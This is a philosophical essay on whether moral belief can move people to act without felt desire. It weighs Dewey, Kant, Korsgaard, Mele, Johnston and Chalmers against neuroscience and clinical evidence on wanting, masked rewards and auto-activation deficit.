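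On this account, desire in the ordinary sense already involves seeing apparent reasons, so it can't be a brute urge that must exist before reasons can move us. Desire also isn't necessary for action. The woman who returns the wallet while planning dinner judges that she has good reason to go, and goes, though her attention isn't insistently drawn to the errand.

A Humean can object that a dispositional desire may be present even when the agent's attention is elsewhere. Warren Quinn challenges this objection with his best-known example, a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good in having the radio on. His disposition may cause him to turn the knob, but it doesn't make turning the knob seem sensible, even to him. The example shows that a bare tendency is not enough to explain why an action appealed to the agent, but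 not that seeing the appeal is enough to make her act.

### Korsgaard on reason and its failures

In *Skepticism about practical reason*, the American Kantian Christine Korsgaard (1986) separates two doubts. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason alone can tell us what to do. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason alone could move us to do it. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism, though Humeans usually present it as an independent objection to Kant.

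Both sides accept that a reason for action must be able to motivate people. Humeans infer that if a consideration leaves someone unmoved, it gives her no reason to act. But Korsgaard thinks reasons need only be able to motivate *rational* people, and nobody is rational all the time. Rage, grief and illness can prevent a reason from motivating someone. If reason requires the woman to return the landlord's wallet, her indifference may show only that she is not being rational. Someone who denies this must already doubt that reason requires her to return it, which is content scepticism.

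Korsgaard argues that such failures occur even in reasoning about the means to our ends, which Hume accepts as a role for reason. Suppose a man wants tea, knows that he has to put the kettle on, and doesn't do it. Hume must say that he doesn't really want tea, or wants something else more. Korsgaard says he may fail to respond to a reason he recognises. We can imagine a being that worked out the means to its ends correctly but was never moved by what it discovered. Human beings are not like that, so even when making tea they have a capacity to be moved by a rational consideration, as well as a desire for tea and a belief about how to make it.

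Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks Korsgaard doesn't answer the sceptic's question of how reasons move people at all. She offers psychological explanations of why reasons fail to move people, but when reasons succeed she says only that the person is rational. She compares this with belief, where nobody needs a special mechanism to be convinced by a sound argument. Russell replies that acting, unlike being convinced, sets a body in motion. Damp may explain why a flame fails to light something, but we can still ask how flames ever set things alight.

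It is fair to ask how reason alone can move us, but Kant himself said that this could not be explained. Humeans are not much better placed to explain how desire moves us, since saying that a man goes to the kettle because he wants tea does not explain how the wanting moves him. They can at least point to animals that act from hunger and apparently do no moral reasoning. Korsgaard's argument therefore succeeds in defending Kant against the objection that failures of motivation refute him. To go further, she needs a positive account of what reason requires, and in a recent article she combines elements of two of Kant's own arguments for the foundation of morality.

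### The background desire to do what is right

The usual Humean reply to all these philosophers is that when a moral belief seems to produce a new desire, that desire comes from an older and more general one. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, quotes David Brink's example of a man who believes that fairness requires him to keep a burdensome promise, and keeps it because he wants to be fair. Without that desire, Brink says, his belief "would lead nowhere (or elsewhere)".

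A background desire of this kind can explain every case so far. The prudent shopper wants his future to go well, and the honest finder wants to do what is right.

Opponents have two objections, depending on how the Humean describes the desire. If it is a desire to do whatever one has reason to do, and every rational person has it, it seems to be another name for being rational. Korsgaard makes a similar point against Bernard Williams, who held that reasons must draw on something already in a person's "subjective motivational set". She replies that the set may include a capacity to be moved by reason. The second objection is that if people need a desire before they can respond to any reason, they would seem to need a second desire before they could respond to the fact that some act would satisfy the first.

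If the desire is instead a substantial wish to be moral, it doesn't seem to match what people have in mind. The woman is thinking about a man who has lost his money, not about her own moral record. Even Smith, a Humean about motivation, has argued that a good person cares directly about honesty and other people's welfare, and that someone who cared about them only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality. Overton (1997) adds that some moral beliefs seem to come with their own motive. On this view, a person who can't find the motive can't honestly form the belief either.

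A Humean can say that a general desire to do right moves the finder without being in her thoughts, as a driver's wish to stay alive does when she slows down for a bend. Or he can replace the general desire with several particular ones, such as a desire not to steal and a concern for people in difficulty. This is truer to how she thinks, but it makes it harder to explain what happens when she changes her mind. Suppose she has always kept small sums that she found, until a friend convinces her that this is wrong too, and from then on she hands them in. A general desire to do right would explain why her conduct followed her judgement, but few people recognise such a desire in themselves. A desire not to steal would explain the change only if the friend had persuaded her that keeping small sums *is* stealing.

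That is a real problem but not a refutation, because many people sometimes ask what the right thing to do is before they know the answer. A juror may want to reach the right verdict without yet favouring either side, and this general desire is neither empty nor a fetish.

### The argument from listlessness

The best evidence that belief is not enough to motivate us comes from people whose beliefs stop moving them. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker observed that tiredness, apathy or despair can leave someone less and less moved by what she thinks good, even if she doesn't think there is any less good to be had. In such a state, he writes, "one sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or interest to pursue it.

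Alfred Mele turned the observation into an argument in 1996. He imagines a woman who has helped her ailing uncle for years, believing that she is morally required to. Her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she falls into a deep depression. She still believes that she ought to help her uncle, but now has no motivation whatever to do so. The argument runs:

1. It is possible to believe that one is morally required to do something and have no motivation to do it.
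2. If believing this were in itself a way of being motivated, that would be impossible.
3. So believing it is not in itself a way of being motivated.

One could reject the first step by saying that the woman no longer has a real moral belief. Mele thinks this leads to absurdity. Depression could presumably stop any moral belief from motivating the person who holds it, so if a belief that can stop motivating someone was never a moral belief, perhaps nobody has ever had one.

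In another version, Mele imagines a planet whose inhabitants act morally only because of a standing desire to do what morality requires. Psychologists there use brain scans and lie detectors on a depressed woman and find that she still has her moral belief but has lost the desire. Smith (1997) objects that Mele's opponents should reject the story's starting assumption, because they deny that moral action needs any such desire. He also warns that one could tell a similar story about a perfectly rational person who is unmoved by her moral beliefs. Anyone who thinks, as Smith does, that being unmoved in this way is always irrational should be wary of using Mele's argument.

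Overton accepts that the woman keeps her moral beliefs but thinks she has lost the power of moral judgement. She can remember what she owes her uncle and even deduce new duties from principles, but she can no longer reach a new verdict by feeling, and Overton says we wouldn't consult her about a moral problem. This seems too harsh, since a bereaved woman who can't get up to visit her own uncle might still give a friend wise advice about the friend's uncle.

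Mele's argument refutes the strongest view, that a moral belief motivates whoever has it, whatever her condition. It doesn't show that belief never moves anyone by itself. Swartzer points out that this conclusion requires a further principle, that if a person can be in a state without being moved, that state is never the original source of anyone's motivation. He argues that desire fails this test too. He cites Caitlin Davies, who said of her depression that it didn't matter how much she wanted to go out and see her friends, because she couldn't. Russell Goddard had electroshock treatment so that he could go to his son's wedding, but when the day came he couldn't get out of bed. "It broke my heart," he said. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the writer likewise recalls wanting desperately to get up and feeling as if handcuffed to the bedposts.

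If these people wanted what they say they wanted, then desires can also be present and fail to move. Mele answers a similar objection by saying that nobody desires to do what she is convinced she can't do, and that she can only wish for it. Depressed people often expect to fail, so perhaps Goddard only wished he could go. But then Mele's bereaved woman may be unmoved because she thinks she would fail her uncle, and her case is no longer evidence against the view that belief can move us without a prior desire. Alternatively, depression may block a desire without removing it. Yu argues in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that severely depressed people plausibly keep dispositional desires which their illness masks. A Humean who says this must let his opponents say that depression also masks a moral belief's power to move us.

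Korsgaard answers in this way, since she always counted illness among the things that stop a reason from moving someone. Dancy can say that a belief which moves a person by itself on one occasion may fail to on another. Not being depressed might be necessary for beliefs to move people without itself being a motive, just as a match needs oxygen to light but isn't struck by it. Humeans will suspect that the missing condition is really a desire. The testimony Swartzer collects is evidence against this, because Davies and Goddard don't seem to have lacked desire.

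Real depression may not fit Mele's description. Cholbi, in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011), insists that the argument could be credible only if it relied on the actual clinical disorder rather than an invented listlessness. Swartzer, citing Cholbi, reports some evidence that depressed people mainly lose the motivation to look after their own interests and keep more of their moral motivation. If so, the bereaved woman would be more likely to stop cooking for herself than to abandon her uncle.

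Goddard's case also bears on Dewey. Goddard felt that being at his son's wedding was worth a great deal and felt his absence as a loss, but he still did not get out of bed. What he felt is very nearly what Dewey describes as the interest that moves an agent. Dewey can say that illness stood in the way, as it surely did, but Korsgaard says the same when reason fails to move someone.

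## The view that a motive must be felt

Goddard's case shows that feeling the worth of an end is sometimes not enough to get a person out of bed. Premise 2 could still be true, because Dewey needs only the claim that nobody acts without such a feeling. The philosophers closest to him today claim instead that a desire nobody feels lacks something important. Many of them start from Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios.

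### What the man with the radios lacks

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Quinn imagines being a man who turns on every radio he sees but has no wish to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the man's movements are not mere reflexes. He will enter a room because he believes it contains radios, but will stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. Since his behaviour serves a goal and responds to his beliefs, Smith's dispositional account implies that he wants the radios on.

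Yet his behaviour would baffle him. If someone asked why he was crossing the room, he could say only that he keeps doing this. Like Quinn, Milona and Schroeder (2023), in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, distinguish motivation that makes an action intelligible from motivation that merely explains it.

The woman returning the wallet may also be thinking about something else as she walks, but if a friend stops her, she can say that the wallet belongs to a man in the next street. Quinn thinks the man with the radios lacks the thought that turning them on leads to something good or away from something bad. That thought need not involve any feeling, so a defender of premise 2 needs a different answer.

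### Seeing the appeal of a thing

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) uses "affect" to mean being drawn to things or repelled by them. He thinks affect shows us what is appealing or repellent about things, much as sight shows us their colours. He changes Quinn's example to an urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, in someone who has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. He compares this person to a clairvoyant who is suddenly convinced of what is happening next door, although he sees and hears nothing. The clairvoyant would wonder why he believed it, whereas someone who heard the same events through the wall would not.

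Johnston says that affect has authority, meaning that it can make an action seem fitting to the person who does it. He distinguishes authority from effectiveness, the power to produce action. The urge to turn doorknobs, for example, may be very effective without having any authority.

He also rejects Quinn's view that a judgement of value would be enough. He imagines wanting to put on weight to look more imposing, and forcing down his fifth protein bar of the day. He judges that eating it has some value, but nothing about it appeals to him, and he thinks, "Why on earth am I doing this?" A chess addict, by contrast, may believe chess is ruining his life and wish he didn't want to play, but he still understands why he plays, because he loves the game.

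The chess player is good evidence that feeling can make an action intelligible without a favourable judgement. The protein bar is weaker evidence that a favourable judgement can't make one intelligible without feeling. The bar tastes horrible, so the man eating it asks why he is doing so. Unlike the man with the radios, he has an answer, because the bar will help him gain weight.

A better case for Johnston is the lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. Halfway through a lecture, he begins to hear his own words as if overhearing them in a bus station. He still believes the course is good for his students, and he forces himself to continue because he judges it his duty, but the performance seems hollow to him. He has lost something that matters, but he still knows why he is lecturing, and he finishes.

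In *Sensing values?*, Wedgwood (2001) doubts that Johnston has shown that we literally sense values, but allows that feelings may disclose them in some other way. That weaker claim is enough to explain one of Johnston's best examples. Many experienced target-shooters wince and miss when they first aim at an animal, even at close range. Johnston thinks their revulsion shows them something about what they are about to do, and that part of becoming a hunter is learning to ignore it.

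If Johnston is right, Dewey described felt interest well when he said that the agent feels the end as valuable. But Johnston's case for taking feeling seriously also counts against premise 3, that every feeling that moves us is ultimately a desire for pleasure, because the shooters' revulsion is about the animal's body rather than their own comfort.

### Felt desires and reasons

Smithies and Weiss use the radio example in an argument about reasons. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to conclude, on reflection, that she has one. The man with the radios reflects and finds nothing in favour of turning them on, and he has to discover his disposition by observing his own behaviour. If he felt attracted to turning them on, he could notice the feeling, and it would give him some reason to do it by presenting the act in a favourable light. The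 reason might be very poor. Smithies and Weiss accept that a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though he has a much stronger reason not to, because it will make him sick.

They also argue that feelings can give reasons to someone who has no matching belief. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, though it may have no idea of goodness. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn's sympathy gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck believes morality requires him to turn Jim in. And if the man with the radios came to believe, without any grounds, that turning them on was worthwhile, his belief would give him no reason to do it.

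These cases show that a judgement of value is not always necessary and that a groundless one is not sufficient. They do not settle whether a well-founded judgement could give someone a reason without any feeling. Smithies and Weiss agree that it could. They say that a person who sees someone suffering and feels nothing may still have a reason to help, because she has reason to believe that relieving suffering is good. The same is true of a woman who feels nothing for the landlord but has good grounds for thinking he should have his money.

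Other philosophers doubt that the feel of a desire is what gives us reasons. In *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, Shaw (2021) proposes explaining these reasons by the function of felt desires instead. Hunger might give a man a reason to eat because of what it does for him, in which case an unfelt state that did the same might also give him a reason. McCormack (2023) compares views like Johnston's, on which desire resembles perception, with Alex Gregory's view that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. If Gregory is right, the woman's belief that she has a reason to return the wallet is already a desire to return it, whether or not she feels anything.

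Smithies and Weiss hold that a person can act on a desire without feeling it at the time. A man who hates the taste of tomatoes may avoid them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, without thinking about the taste. He still has the desire to avoid them because he would feel revulsion if he thought about eating one. This desire is dispositional, but it counts as a desire because he is disposed to feel something, not because he is disposed to act.

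Smithies later defined this disposition more exactly in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena wants Demetrius to love her. She knows he doesn't, so she can't be pleased that he does, but she takes pleasure in his love when she imagines it. Although the theory links every desire to pleasure, it doesn't support premise 3 either. Smithies points out that parents may enjoy caring for their children without doing it for the enjoyment.

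### Moving someone and making sense to her

Even if these arguments all succeed, they show only that an action makes more sense to the agent, or is more reasonable, when she feels or would feel its appeal. Dewey claimed that without feeling there would be no action. The man with the radios is a counterexample, since he feels no attraction to turning them on and crosses the room anyway.

The defenders of felt desire mostly accept that a motive need not be felt. Smithies and Weiss write that affective experience "is not necessary for motivating action", and they imagine a creature that has no such experience but whose other states move it exactly as our feelings move us. Johnston compares people who do right with no feeling for it to an archer with no fingers who wins a gold medal. He thinks it would be foolish to hold the archer up as an ideal, but he doesn't deny that people can do right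 without the feeling.

Smithies concedes even more in reply to the philosopher Fred Feldman, who had objected that a Kantian might do his duty while taking no pleasure in doing it or in the thought of it. Smithies says that such a man may have no desire to do his duty, and may do it only because he believes it is right. He recognises that this means rejecting the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that every action needs a desire. This is a natural result of tying desire to feeling almost as closely as Dewey did, because the more feeling we build into desire, the harder it is to find a desire behind everything people do.

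Smithies also argues that someone can have a desire without being motivated to act on it. He borrows David Lewis's example of an imaginary madman who feels pain just as we do. When the madman holds his hand over a flame, it hurts and he hates it, but this moves him to keep his hand there. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop, although he has no tendency to make it stop. Dewey could hardly accept this, since he introduced felt interest to explain what gets people to act.

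Dewey could reply that he was talking about conduct, not every movement a person makes. In his 1894 *Syllabus* he said that an act is the agent's own only if it appeals to him and has value for him. The case of the man with the radios would then not show that anyone acts without felt interest, because turning on radios is not fully his own conduct. Döring makes a similarly restricted claim in *Seeing What to Do* (2007). She says that a theory of practical reason must explain how reasons can move us, and argues that only emotion can explain this.

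With this restriction, premise 2 is more plausible but harder to use against Kant. Suppose the woman returns the landlord's wallet because she judges that the money is his, though she feels nothing for him. She understands what she is doing and would defend it if anyone asked. Saying that this isn't her own conduct because she felt nothing assumes what Dewey has to prove.

The present-day claim most like Dewey's comes from the psychology of decision-making. Carruthers says valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a mental state, is increasingly thought to be the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in other animals as well as in humans. This is a claim about what causes action, but it concerns decisions made without explicit reasoning, so a dutiful person who reasons her way to a decision may be an exception. And because Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious, an option's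 valence might move someone who doesn't feel it.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

To test Dewey's claim, we need an example of someone who acts for good reasons but has no feelings. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers describes such beings to ask which beings matter morally for their own sake. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or any other emotion. A Vulcan wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment, but she might do scientific research or help the people around her because she judges these things to be important.

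On Dewey's view, she would do nothing. Kant seems to have agreed, at least in his lectures on metaphysics. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Kant imagines rational beings with any amount of knowledge but no capacity for pleasure or displeasure, and says "they would cognize all objects without being moved by them". This is further evidence that Kant accepted much of premise 2.

McGinn, in *Emotion and Logic*, doubts that anyone could reason without emotion. He argues that reasoning has a goal, so it needs a motive, such as a desire for the truth or the pleasure of reasoning well. He thinks that Spock loves science in his quiet way. That may well be true, but while the pleasure of reasoning well is a feeling, a desire for the truth might be only a tendency to look for it, which a Vulcan could have without emotion.

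Chalmers gives much the same answer to the objection that Vulcans would have no desires. They have broad goals and particular projects, believe these are worth pursuing, and do what they expect will achieve them. He thinks some human desires depend on feeling and others on judging something to be important, and that Vulcans have only desires of the second kind. He also thinks a Vulcan differs from the man with the radios because she can say what is good about what she is doing.

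Chalmers reports Smithies's objection that a judgement of value can only pass on justification it receives from its grounds, and that those grounds must lie in feeling. Chalmers answers that one could argue in the same way that beliefs about mathematics need support from something other than belief. Philosophers have several replies to that argument, such as that some beliefs need no further support or that intuitions support them. Chalmers sees no reason why these replies should work for mathematics but not for value.

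Chalmers's answer is convincing about intelligibility. A Vulcan who found the wallet could think that the money belongs to someone else, that he probably needs it, and that his house is nearby. She would then know why she was going there. It is hard to say what justifies her belief that his needs matter, but the same is true of our belief, and feeling sympathy doesn't settle the question.

Chalmers discusses Luke Roelofs's response to the Vulcans. Roelofs suggests that a being matters morally if it has conscious states that motivate it, which include feelings and may also include evaluative beliefs. Someone could similarly revise premise 2 to say that an agent must be conscious of an end as worth pursuing, even if this consciousness is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Dewey's talk of feeling an end as valuable could, at a stretch, mean this. But the revised premise would not help Dewey against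 Kant, because premise 3 is about feelings that amount to a desire for pleasure, and a Vulcan's conscious judgement that she ought to return the wallet is not such a feeling.

Chalmers knows of no human who is a Vulcan. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no suffering, fear or anxiety, but she has plenty of positive feelings. So the Vulcan example suggests that action without feeling is conceivable, but not that humans are capable of it. Dewey may have meant premise 2 only as a claim about humans.

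### Habits and duties

Chalmers thinks people do many mundane things without any feeling. The woman who returns a wallet while planning dinner seems to be an example. So does Johnston's lecturer, who had been talking on autopilot before he noticed that the lecture left him cold. At that point neither a sense of its appeal nor a thought of duty kept him going, yet he went on speaking in sentences his students enjoyed.

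But people may not always notice what they feel. Johnston discusses the state that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called flow, in which someone is so absorbed in an activity that she has no attention left to evaluate it. Someone in flow finds the activity so appealing that she will do it for its own sake, even when it is difficult or dangerous. A climber in this state might say afterwards that she had felt nothing, and Johnston would say she was wrong. Dewey's boy building a boat may be in the same state. But the lecturer and the woman with the wallet aren't absorbed in what they are doing, because they are thinking about other things.

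Johnston thinks that affect is almost always present, and that a thing's appeal can come in any degree, including zero, so a cool appraisal may be the appropriate response to something dull. This is sensible about dull things, but using it to defend premise 2 would be risky, because if a feeling of degree zero counts as a feeling, nobody could ever find an action without one.

People often have strong feelings when they act from duty. The woman returning the landlord's wallet may resent him, and she may also dread feeling guilty if she keeps his money. But having these feelings doesn't show that they move her, and her resentment plainly doesn't move her to return it. In *Feeling Like It* (2021), the Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues that when a person feels like doing something, an instinctive part of them is already active, but they still have to decide whether to go along with it.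 If this is how inclination works, the woman may feel like keeping the money and decide not to, without ever feeling like giving it back.

A defender of premise 2 could use what Smithies and Weiss say about tomatoes, and claim only that we would feel whatever moves us if we thought about it. The woman planning dinner may well meet this condition, but a feeling she doesn't have as she walks can't make her motive impure.

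## Clinical and experimental evidence on action and feeling

A woman who returns a wallet while planning dinner can't tell from memory whether she felt nothing or had a feeling she didn't notice. Experimenters can do a little better by offering people rewards too faint to notice, or by studying patients whose brain damage has changed what they feel or do, and checking whether they still act. Most of this work concerns food, drugs and small sums of money, so it bears more directly on premises 1 and 2 as claims about action in general than as claims about moral action.

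### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. The psychologist Kent Berridge tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. An experimenter can therefore judge whether a rat likes a taste without testing whether it will work for more.

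*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions deep in the brain. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it.

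Berridge concluded that dopamine is needed for what he calls "wanting", not for liking. He uses quotation marks because he means a pull towards a reward, or towards a cue for one, that an animal or person need not be aware of. The evidence from humans is similar. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such things. Drugs that suppress dopamine make people report less wanting but not less liking. Robinson and Berridge think that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to drug cues for months or years. An addict may then have a strong urge to take a drug that he no longer much likes and doesn't expect to like.

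This counts against premise 3. If everything that moves us were a desire for pleasure, the addict's motivation should fall along with the pleasure he expects. It counts much less against premise 2, which is about how an end attracts us before we act, not how much we enjoy it afterwards. A craving is a felt pull, and cravings plainly matter. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of craving and reactions to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Dewey could accept all this, though he would have to stop saying that the agent looks forward to the end with pleasure.

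Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge thinks. In his theory, genes specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification makes an animal both work for a reward and respond emotionally to receiving it. He describes "wanting" in Berridge's sense as conditioned approach, a learned tendency to move towards rewards and their cues. This tendency can influence actions aimed at a reward, but it is not obviously the same as having the reward as a goal.

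Rolls gives a good reason to expect that wanting and liking would normally go together, but damage or drugs could still separate them, and the rat results are hard to explain otherwise. Brain scans of healthy people provide weaker evidence. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) reports that activity in one region differed between food offers that people went on to accept and those they declined, while activity in another tracked whether juice arrived. This fits Berridge's distinction, but the researchers did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice, and they call their interpretation inferential.

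### Rewards that people cannot see or feel

A direct test of premise 2 requires people who work for something while feeling no attraction to it. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) came fairly close to such a test with five volunteers who had histories of injecting heroin. Each weekday, a volunteer could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. The injection contained either morphine or a placebo, and its contents and dose stayed the same all week.

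The volunteers would not keep working for the placebo. Four of the five kept working for the lowest dose, 3.75 mg, although their reports of its effects did not differ from those for the placebo. All five worked for the three higher doses, but volunteers reported liking the drug only at the highest, 30 mg.

Marian Fischman found something similar with cocaine. Robinson and Berridge describe a session in which users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users insisted that both were placebos and that they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

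In both experiments people worked for a drug without any pleasure they could report. But the researchers asked what the drug felt like, whereas premise 2 is about what drew people to the lever. The heroin users may have felt a craving as they pressed. If so, the craving was odd, because the weak dose sustained it and the placebo did not, even though the volunteers could not tell the two apart. The weak dose may also have given slight relief that none of the questionnaires detected. There were only five volunteers, so I would not put much weight on the exact dose at which they worked for the drug without reporting pleasure.

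Opioid users weigh morphine against money, as people do with desires and not with reflexes. This is evidence that the 3,000 lever presses expressed a desire rather than a drilled response. *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000) let five opioid users divide their work between the two. When the pay for each block of work doubled from $1 to $2, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had previously kept them going, but not for the largest. However, the men may have felt even the smallest doses in this study.

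In the best-known experiment of this kind, Pessiglione and colleagues (2007, *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*) had nine men and nine women squeeze a handgrip in a brain scanner. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound or a penny appeared between two masking images for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. Participants believed that the harder they squeezed, the larger the share of the coin they would keep, but everyone was paid £30.

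People nearly always saw the coin when it was shown for 100 milliseconds, and almost always said they hadn't when it was shown for 50 or 17. They squeezed harder for the pound at all three durations. The ventral pallidum, which receives signals about rewards and passes them on towards the areas that control movement, was also more active for the pound at 100 and 50 milliseconds, but not at 17.

The result at 50 milliseconds is weaker than it looks. When the experimenters made people guess which coin they had been shown, only six of the 18 guessed at chance level, so most had picked up something. People's skin also conducted electricity better after a pound than after a penny, a sign of emotional arousal, and they may have felt that arousal without knowing its cause. At 17 milliseconds, all 18 guessed at chance and their skin response did not differ significantly between the coins, yet they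 still squeezed harder for the pound. This is the experiment's best evidence against premise 2, but the researchers had skin recordings for only 12 people, so they could easily have missed a small difference. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction.

A defender of Dewey could also reply that everyone in the scanner knew there was money to be won and was trying to win it. Their felt interest in money could explain why they squeezed at all, and the unseen coin affected only how hard they squeezed. This reply is fair, but the defender must then concede that something moved a person to squeeze harder on some trials than on others, and that she apparently did not have to feel it.

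It is less clear that the extra effort came from a desire. *Splitting Motivation* reports a later experiment in which researchers flashed the coin to one side of the visual field, so the information went to one half of the brain. Only the hand controlled by that half squeezed harder for the larger sum. The researchers concluded that one side of the body can be motivated independently of the other. The woman who takes another road when hers is closed shows that she has a goal by using whatever means will achieve it. Someone who wants a pound more than a penny should likewise squeeze harder with either hand. The unseen coin seems to have made one set of muscles work harder without giving the person a goal.

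Later work supports parts of the result. Takarada and Nozaki (2014), in *Maximal Voluntary Force Strengthened by the Enhancement of Motor System State*, found that people's strongest grip became stronger when barely visible words about exertion came with a reward, but the reward was clearly visible. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026) reports that the grip of 29 people varied with how much money they expected to gain or lose. This confirms the already accepted effect of money on effort but adds no evidence about the effect of unseen coins.

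Pessiglione's experiment hid the reward. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) reports two studies in which people could see the reward, a drink, but not the happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice before it was offered. In the first study, thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones. In the second, thirsty people shown happy faces would pay more for the drink and wanted more of it. The faces did not change how people said they felt in either study.

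Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, take results like these to show that people can have a positive or negative reaction without being aware of it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. In *Affective realism*, a web note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she holds that people do feel the reaction and are unaware only of its source and its effects on them.

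Asking the drinkers again would not settle this, because a rating scale may miss a slight or brief feeling. But anyone who says they had such a feeling attributes to them something they denied, and critics accuse Humeans of doing the same when Humeans appeal to unnoticed desires. The dispute may not matter much for Dewey's purposes. In the second study, people were asked whether they wanted more to drink, and the smiles led them to report a stronger desire. They were aware of the desire, if not of the mood behind it, so premise 2 could be true of them.

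Participants in these experiments squeezed a handle for a coin, which takes about a second and involves no principle about what one ought to do. Some neurological patients come closer to the conduct Dewey and Kant had in mind.

### Patients who act only when someone prompts them

The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help turn motives into movement. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, described three patients with damage to these cells on both sides of the brain after poisoning. The patients had normal intellects and could move with little or no difficulty, but they did almost nothing unless someone stimulated them. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, gave the condition its present name and noted that patients typically say their minds are empty without stimulation from others.

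Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica who had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest. When they found her after sunset, she had not moved. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she did not follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved.

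Suppose someone had left a wallet beside her on the bench. Going by the descriptions of such patients, she could probably have said that it should go back to its owner, and taken it to him if her parents had told her to. Alone, she would have stayed where she was, despite having all the knowledge she needed. This would support premise 1 only if she had thought of returning the wallet, because the premise is about people who have an end in mind and remain unmoved. If her mind was as empty as other patients say theirs are, she may never have had the thought that she should return it.

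Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a better case, a man who stopped swimming, came within seconds of drowning, and later told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore." He presumably still knew that people who stop swimming drown. By his own account he lacked a desire, as a Humean would expect, but a patient's later description is not strong evidence about what failed in his brain.

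Habib's most interesting patient for Dewey's argument is a 60-year-old university professor who had small strokes on both sides of the brain. Before the strokes, he used to start work at three in the morning, and he loved gardening, reading and fine food. Afterwards, he sat motionless and silent until someone asked him a question. Over the next seven years he never seemed sad, anxious or bored. He told his doctors, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." He added that he had no appetite and ate only "by principle".

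If we take him at his word, premise 2 is false, because he got up, ate and did some of his teaching without feeling that any of it was worth having. But he is a less clear example than the quotation suggests of what a Kantian might hope to find, a man who acts only on the thought of what he ought to do. The professor also said that he taught as a matter of routine, and he had stopped doing most of what he used to do. Habit, including regular mealtimes, and other people's expectations may explain much of what remained. His case is fair evidence that people can do some ordinary things without felt interest, but that most people would do far less without it.

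His emotional life had also become flat, as is common in this condition. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, studied what happens when the emotional reaction survives. They gave the handgrip to 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and compared them with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze, and in the other the patients could win different sums depending on how hard they squeezed.

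The patients with Parkinson's and those with auto-activation deficit all squeezed as instructed, and the two groups had similar skin responses to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when there was more to win. The researchers concluded that the damage in auto-activation deficit disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

A skin response is not a feeling, however. Perhaps these patients felt the appeal of the money but it did not move them to act, as happened to Goddard on the day of his son's wedding. If so, felt interest is not enough for action. Alternatively, their skin may have reacted without their feeling any interest in the money, in which case their lack of special effort is what Dewey would predict. Neither reading refutes premise 2. The comparison group was also limited, since Parkinson's disease itself often brings apathy.

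These patients could act on someone else's command when a reward could not move them. This raises a question about Kant, who thinks of duty as a command. But he holds that the moral law moves us only as a law we give ourselves, and these patients couldn't give themselves things to do.

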